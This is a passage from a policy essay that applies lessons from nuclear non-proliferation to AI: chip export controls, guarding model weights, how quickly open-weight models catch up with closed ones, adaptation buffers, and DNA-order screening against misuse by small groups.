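Several lessons from nuclear controls still apply to AI training. Suppliers can achieve more together, especially if they tell one another which customers they have refused, and there are fewer suppliers to coordinate than there were for centrifuge parts. Chip controls have to cover resale, as nuclear controls do, but also rental. Governments can count the chips in large data centres and estimate how soon a country could train a given model, but they have to repeat the estimate as methods improve. Krawec's public database would be a practical place to start while no agency can demand inventories.

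The reliable supply of fuel is also worth copying. Countries that can count on access to good foreign models have less reason to train their own, just as cheap fuel gave most countries little reason to enrich uranium. An agreement between rivals would be harder to reproduce. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* describes how the United States and the Soviet Union began to cooperate tacitly in the 1960s to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. According to one study in Hatz's review, their treaty became possible only once each could destroy the other and both saw an interest in keeping the weapons from everyone else. The United States and China do not yet share a comparable view of what a stable balance in AI would be.

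### A small group that wants last year's capability

A small group that wants to attack a hospital network or make a pathogen needs a model that is good enough for the task, not the best in the world. By most estimates, open-weight models catch up with closed ones in three to eight months, so the group can probably download a model close to last year's best. It doesn't need a training run or experts in large-scale computing. It can rent chips to run the model or wait until less powerful hardware is enough. Toner writes that a task requiring a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later.

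Almost every row of the table would be different for this group. The scarce chips, the minimum scale and the visible data centre were obstacles for whoever trained the model, and this group has the trained model without having faced them. Toner considers export controls useless against someone with eight chips in a basement. The American rule of November 2026 has a threshold of about 750 chips and is not meant to cover such a person.

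Sastry and colleagues find it striking that nobody has committed an act of nuclear terrorism since nuclear weapons were invented, and they partly credit the nuclear control system. That record is a poor guide for AI, because a terrorist group with a perfect bomb design would still need enriched uranium, while a group that downloads a model already has the part that was expensive to make.

Last year's capability is not always dangerous. Horowitz and Kahn wrote in 2025 that it was still uncertain whether AI posed a real or hypothetical risk of helping unskilled people build weapons of mass destruction. The evidence is stronger for cyberattacks, since an open-weight model turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks in 2026. Once a public model is capable enough to be dangerous, a group that has saved a copy can keep it indefinitely.

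The main nuclear lesson that still applies to AI is to guard the finished product. A company can protect the weights of a new model as a government protects weapons material, and can delay or refuse an open release. This works only until another developer releases an equally good model. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) note in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that limiting the spread of AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that such limits block helpful uses along with harmful ones. They want governments to do more to reduce the harm that a widely available capability can do.

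Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an adaptation buffer. Hospitals and power companies could use it to strengthen their computer systems, and health agencies could improve disease monitoring. Kapoor and Narayanan also favour this approach. They warn that a serious attempt to keep capabilities from spreading would lead governments to license models and restrict open release, and then to take more intrusive measures as the technology improved. They point out that automated tools have for years been better than people at finding software flaws, that these tools are freely available, and that defenders learned to use them. They admit that the change was painful and that schools, hospitals and small government agencies are still poorly protected.

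The weakness of this plan is that the buffer may be too short. A few months may be enough to fix a browser but not to replace the old equipment in a power grid. Toner accepts that adaptation could fail to prevent a catastrophe if AI advances very quickly or several new threats arrive together.

Controlling physical materials can still help against biological attacks, though at a later stage than in the nuclear case. A group with a capable model would still need laboratory equipment and, for many pathogens, synthetic DNA. Suppliers can screen DNA orders whether or not the customer used AI. A group planning a cyberattack needs no special material, so suppliers have nothing comparable to screen.
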